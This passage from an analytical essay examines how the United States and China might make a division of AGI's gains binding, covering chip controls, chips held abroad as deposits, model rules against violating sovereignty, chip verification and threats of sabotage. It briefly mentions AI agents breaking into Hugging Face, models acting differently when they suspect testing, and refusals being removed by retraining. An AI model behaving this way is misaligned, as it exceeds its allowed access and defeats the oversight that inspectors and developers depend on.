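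A promise of such a small share is also more credible. The loser can keep a share up to the amount the winner would lose by seizing it. If seizing China's 1 per cent would cost the winner 1 per cent of its own vast wealth, the winner has no material reason to try. In this respect, abundance eases the commitment problem as well as making the stakes easier to divide.

In Bostrom's extreme case, one slightly generous person ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 per cent of them, which is enough for everyone alive to have ten solar systems. But Bostrom also lists reasons for doubt. Generous people and charities might behave differently after such a transformation. Some people want to be ahead of others, and no number of solar systems will satisfy them. The prospect may also seem too unreal to calm a government that is considering desperate measures now. In addition, the experiments on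 sacred values found that some people become angrier when someone offers to pay them.

Wealth also cannot buy security from a winner that can take the wealth back. Much like Fearon, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if nuclear deterrence survives, a nuclear power that lost the race could still defend its own territory. But it would lose influence abroad. A defeated United States, for example, could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Side payments would then have a clear use, because the loser could provide its own security and the winner could compensate it for some of its lost influence.

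Goldstein and Salib think that if AGI allowed the winner to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, the winner might demand tribute from the loser. The loser could try to protect itself by spending its share on new weapons, but the winner would have good reason to forbid this. In the example where output grows a hundredfold, a 1 per cent share equals what both sides together produce today, enough to pay for very large armed forces. A winner that feared rearmament might take the loser's share for its own safety, even if it had no use for the money.

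### Chip controls

Governments have so far built little of what these proposals require. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) find in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance lacks systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits. Between the two leading powers, the main policy is to deny access. The United States, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI has the most strategic importance.

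Export controls on chips do not by themselves stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in a data centre outside China, and American lawmakers have sought to restrict this remote access too. A provider can end a rental far more easily than it can recover a chip it has delivered, so a follower that relied on renting could quickly lose access to the chips it needs.

In Powell's terms, controls that widen the American lead also reduce what the United States can credibly promise, so a follower that would have accepted the best American offer without them might fight instead. Supporters of the controls can reply that a follower with few chips is unlikely to win a race and so has less reason to enter one. This reply is fairly strong as long as China's government does not treat AGI as a decisive prize. If it began to, the same controls would give it a reason to act before the gap grew wider.

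The controls also give the United States something to trade. It could grant export licences a few at a time in return for Chinese restraint, and stop if China did not keep the agreement. Washington could not easily take back chips once they were delivered, so supplying them would reassure Beijing more than offering remote access, but would also be harder for Washington to approve.

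## Ways to make a division binding

If Washington granted export licences a few at a time, China would have a continuing reason to keep a bargain. But the licences would do little to hold the United States to its side once American AI had pulled far ahead. China, as the follower, needs something that would still constrain the United States after the balance of power has changed.

The worked example shows how strong that constraint would have to be. The follower fights unless a deal gives it at least 4 of a stream worth 10. Today's flow provides only 1, so the follower also needs a third of everything that comes afterwards. That third will be worth 3.33 when AGI arrives, which leaves the leader with 6.67. The amount the leader could gain by breaking its promise depends on how far power has shifted by then.

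| The leader's position after the shift | What it could take by force | What it gains by breaking its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 95% of the time | 7.6 | 0.93 |
| Always wins, but war destroys a fifth | 8 | 1.33 |
| Takes everything at no cost | 10 | 3.33 |

If a period is a year, a leader that would win 95 per cent of the time keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least about a year of the two sides' combined output. For a leader that could take everything without loss, the penalty would have to be more than three years' combined output.

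### Why promises lose their force

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. Although companies build the AI, they focus on the government because it could buy what it needs and because rivals may see little difference between it and the companies. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

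The shift in power is itself one obstacle to a binding division, because a penalty that would restrain the United States today may do little to restrain it later. If AGI made the economy a hundred times larger, a fine equal to a year of today's output would amount to less than four days of the larger economy's output.

The other obstacle is that intentions change. Elections and appointments bring in new decision-makers, and people who have never held overwhelming power may want to use it once they have it. In an appendix, Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units of value by fighting now and 100 by being dominated. It should hold back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most 20%. A rival that saw a 25% chance of an aggressive successor should therefore attack, even if it fully trusted the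 current president.

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty that comes with new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. But if a new leader breaks an arms control agreement between near equals, the other side can start arming again, which would not help a state that has fallen hopelessly behind in an AI race.

The same threshold explains why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the hardest one. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use one for conquest. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, it puts the risk of domination at 12.5 per cent and should hold back without any reassurance. If it becomes 90 per cent sure of each of the first two, reassurance matters, but it only has to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of American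 aggression below about 25 per cent for the rival to hold back.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Private assurances cost nothing to give, so a rival has little reason to believe them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost that might make a promise more convincing:

- sunk costs, which a state pays at once and never recovers, such as the expense of mobilising troops;
- instalment costs, which it will pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base;
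- tied hands, where it pays only if it breaks its promise;
- reducible costs, which it pays at once but recovers if it keeps its promise.

Their appendices test these in a simple game. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating its rival later, while an aggressive leader would gain 50. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces.

Sunk costs do not distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 50. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

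Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader has no reason to break the promise, so the rival does not need to know the leader's character. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive leader still gains 10 by breaking the promise.

In most versions of the game, both kinds of leader make the promise, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces. This changes if an aggressive leader fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If it counts leaving the advantage unused as a loss of 30, and the penalty is over 70, it would rather fight at once, at a loss of 20, than bind itself. Only a restrained leader would then make the promise, so the rival would learn which kind it faced, but an aggressive leader's refusal would lead to war.

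The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is the anger of voters and other governments. Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other governments can punish a state only if it will need something from them later, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might need very little. The United States might still prefer to be admired rather than feared, but it is hard to imagine that admiration would be worth a year's output.

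Congress could also make a first strike harder to order by insisting on a say beforehand. But presidents have often used limited force without its approval, and Congress has enacted none of the recent reform bills that Patell and Guest discuss. A new law would also need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but a first strike with AI-designed weapons might take less time and involve no troops. The president could also order covert action, and exceptions in the reporting rules might keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Stricter rules for secret AI weapons could even backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were close.

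### Deposits that the leader would forfeit

A reducible cost gives the leader a material reason to keep its word. The United States could place money or other assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States attacked. In Patell and Guest's model, the deposit must be worth at least as much as the gain from domination, the same condition as for tied hands. The leader also loses the deposit if its rival attacks anyway, so it has to trust the rival to some extent.

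Deciding when the third party should return the deposit is hard. If it returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until the day after to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

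Another advantage of chips over money is that their value to the leader grows with the AI economy. Suppose the chips abroad account for half of all output after AGI arrives, and replacing them takes two years. Without them, the leader would lose 0.5 in the first year and 0.45 in the second, after discounting. The total of 0.95 is just enough to restrain a leader that would win a war 95 per cent of the time. To restrain a leader that could take everything without losses, replacement would have to take more than ten years.

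A leader powerful enough to conquer its rival might also be able to take the chips back. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, which would force the leader to strike the rival and the host at the same time. Bostrom and Forethought both propose placing some data centres abroad, which could serve as such a deposit. No agreement yet exists under which the United States would forfeit those data centres.

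### Taking domination off the table

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a guarantee that would make domination impossible. Unlike a penalty, it would not have to grow with the temptation to dominate. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate others, such as designing decisive weapons, or AI that had these abilities but refused to use them, whoever gave the order.

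An AI that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. An AI that refused to help with conquest might help build a successor that did not refuse, so each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next, which nobody knows how to ensure. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI without the restriction. Chips with built-in limits might help enforce these restrictions, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such chips could take several years to develop.

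Restrictions could apply to weapons as well. In 1987, Eric Drexler described active shields, which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could manipulate them. An owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also press for rules that it secretly knew how to evade. A missile that shuts down when it crosses a certain border is more practical, because it only has to detect its own location.

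Automatic degradation reverses this design. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would cut power to American military data centres or lock other vital assets. An enemy could try to disable those assets by faking evidence of a strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, though with much lower stakes. Once a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

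Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop unauthorised people from firing them, but these locks do not restrain the government itself. Neither active shields nor automatic degradation exists in the form that Patell and Guest describe. They think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept such a loss of sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should. Both devices would also depend on inspection, because a state could build new weapons without the restrictions.

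### AI that refuses to break a treaty

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States promised to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. Patell and Guest suggest writing this principle into the specifications of American AI, and compare the idea to a 2025 proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for AI that follows treaties. If American forces came to rely on AI to plan and carry out their operations, its refusal to help could seriously hinder an unprovoked attack.

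Developers already write specifications and train their models to follow them, so this device is closer to existing than an active shield is. But the training sometimes fails, and users often get around it. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove trained refusals cheaply with further training. A rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous in another way, because people could not correct it if it turned out to be badly chosen.

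An American court case shows how a government may react to a company's limits. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. It argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026.

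The ruling gives a foreign government good reason to doubt that a developer's rule on sovereignty would survive in the models that matter most. If a company's influence over a model counts as a risk, the Pentagon has a reason to buy models without the rule or to remove it. The ruling does not forbid developers to write such rules, and a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Congress could avoid the objection to company influence by imposing the rule itself, since no company would then be restricting the government, but rivals would still worry that Congress might repeal it.

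They would also have trouble checking that a model followed the rule. Frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, a problem the UK AI Security Institute reported on in December 2026. If such a model refused a foreign inspector's request to help plan an invasion, the inspector could not tell whether the model was following its rule or responding to what looked like a test.

### What inspectors could observe

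Inspectors can check chips more easily than intentions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking chips into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips do no forbidden work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that a state has hidden. The paper considers only whether each task is technically possible, not whether governments would allow it.

They think the first two are possible today. Inspectors could watch data centres with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and only three companies make the memory they need.

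Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss a smaller one. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located large data centres that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to China in general and 3.36 million only to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but a state would not need to hide many chips if better methods let it train dangerous AI with a few thousand.

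Researchers are working on parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, as evidence of what they did. The method does not require a processor that both sides trust, but it does not deal with undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some for detecting secret projects. Such limits would matter more as dangerous AI came to require fewer chips.

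The two governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither agreement is known to include verification, which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders.

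### What inspections give away

Inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also give the inspecting state information that would help it win a war. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this explains why states so often arm when both sides would be better off limiting their weapons.

Suppose an agreement gives two evenly matched states 5 each, and war is worth 4 to each. A state that secretly armed would get 8 if inspectors missed it and 4 if they caught it, because detection would lead to war. To deter secret arming, the inspectors must have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching it. At 75 per cent, arming is worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, the same as keeping the agreement.

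Suppose these inspections also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses. If they raise what the inspecting state could get from a war from 4 to 4.75, it still prefers the agreement. If they raise it to 7, it attacks. Less thorough inspections would reveal less. But if the danger falls only in proportion to the chance of catching cheats, the inspected state is safe only when that chance is at most 25 per cent, which is too low to satisfy the inspecting state.

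Without this trade-off, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspectors were certain to notice the first step towards a decisive weapon, the other side could respond as it would have done without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This is encouraging for AI, because even a winner-take-all prize does not rule out a verified limit. But the limit has to stop the shift in power before it happens, because inspectors can do nothing about a rival that is already dominant.

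Iraq in the 1990s illustrates the problem. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance to inspections as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

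States have overcome this problem when what they wanted to limit was easy to see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since nobody could secretly build a ship that took years to finish in an open dockyard. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would show how poorly armed it was. AI has features of both, since a very large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is designing medicines or weapons.

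The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s is a more hopeful precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections and a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. A record of an AI cluster's traffic could do the same if it showed that the chips had followed the rules without exposing the models. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, though each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it.

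In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and are spread across the whole economy. Inspectors could enter a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's army, but to check an AI model they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state planned to use it.

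Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping military AI recognisable rather than trying to control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry a digital mark, use special chips or run on separate networks. Companies might join to avoid losing government customers. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

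Such a cartel would make ordinary arms races easier to manage, but it would not solve the problem of a decisive lead. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, and that the first to build AGI will not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. They acknowledge that otherwise the incentive to cheat could be too strong for anyone to join. Even without a military mark, a general-purpose model could also help design weapons.

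### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

States could threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to pull too far ahead, instead of trusting inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If every leading state knew its rivals would carry out the threat, none would try for a monopoly. Like verification, the threat is meant to prevent power from shifting.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND. Mazarr sets out their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, because no clear threshold separates acceptable progress from a bid for dominance.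 A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to block their attack. And two states that watched each other constantly for signs of a breakthrough could easily start a war by mistake.

The objection about the number of sites is strong against missile strikes but weaker against covert sabotage, which might need to reach only one training run. But sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly. If each operation delays the leader by six months and succeeds four times in five, the chance of six successes in a row, enough to hold the leader back for three years, is only 26 per cent. The objection that there is no clear threshold is harder to answer. The two governments could agree on one, such as a limit on the size of training runs, but they would need inspectors to check it.

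The threat also works best if each side leaves its own AI projects exposed. Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways a state could reassure its rivals, but points out that no state can maximise both vulnerability and protection. Making the American AI industry vulnerable enough would be difficult because it is so large and spread out, and private companies own so much of it.

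Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence gathering and keeps up in AI. Above all, they would harden their infrastructure and prepare their societies for AI-related attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than racing or restricting progress.

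Mazarr accepts that the promises alone would not be enough. His stronger argument is that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so states should preserve that ability. The worked example supports him. A leader certain to win but sure to lose a third of the stream in the fighting could secure only 6.67 by force, the same amount it keeps under the deal, so it would need no other penalty to keep its promise. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, the two leading powers already have this protection.

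Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. He expected the near future to bring a series of smaller dangers. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits that expectation, but it does not rule out a sudden shift later. In that case, resilience would help only if the weaker side could still retaliate.

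### How large a shift each device could survive

The table ranks the devices from weakest to strongest, using the worked example as a rough scale.

| Device | Largest shift it could survive | What would defeat it | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk and instalment costs | None | An aggressive leader would pay them too | Yes |
| Verified limits and threats of sabotage | None once it has happened, though they might prevent one of any size | Hidden chips, or a leader that rivals can no longer reach | Spying and cyberattacks do, but agreed inspections do not |
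| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | A small one | A government that retrains or replaces the model | Specifications do, but nothing binds the government to such a rule |
| Public promises and laws on the use of force | A small one | A leader that no longer needs its voters' or other states' approval | Yes, in weak forms |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | A 95% chance of winning | Recapture, or replacement in under two years | The data centres do, but the agreement to forfeit them does not |
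| The loser's ability to retaliate | Certain victory, if it would cost the winner a third of the stream | A disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence | Yes, between nuclear powers |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | Total dominance, if they covered the whole arsenal | Deception, or secret weapons without the restrictions | No |
| A guarantee that covers every AI system and its successors | Total dominance, for as long as it held | One hidden system without the guarantee | No |

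The order of the two weak devices in the middle is debatable. Public promises rank slightly higher because a government has to break them more or less openly, but can change a model in secret. If the devices were ranked by how much they could do to keep the peace, verification would be near the top, because it could prevent the shift, while the others have to remain binding after it.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, which helps when the penalties add up. If the penalty to the leader were 0.95 from losing its chips abroad and another 0.4 from the reaction of voters and allies, the total of 1.35 would be just enough to restrain a leader that was certain to win but would lose a fifth of the stream in the fighting. That is still far below the 3.33 needed against total dominance. Combining measures helps less when a single event would defeat them all, as a secret AI project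 might defeat both a model's rules and the limits on weapons.

Nuclear retaliation is the only existing commitment device that could survive the largest shifts in power, and states would probably need years of cooperation to build others. Rivals would therefore have to start with weaker devices while the gap between them was still small, and use the time to make stronger ones possible. A follower that expected the leader to gain total dominance before the stronger devices were ready would have little reason to wait.
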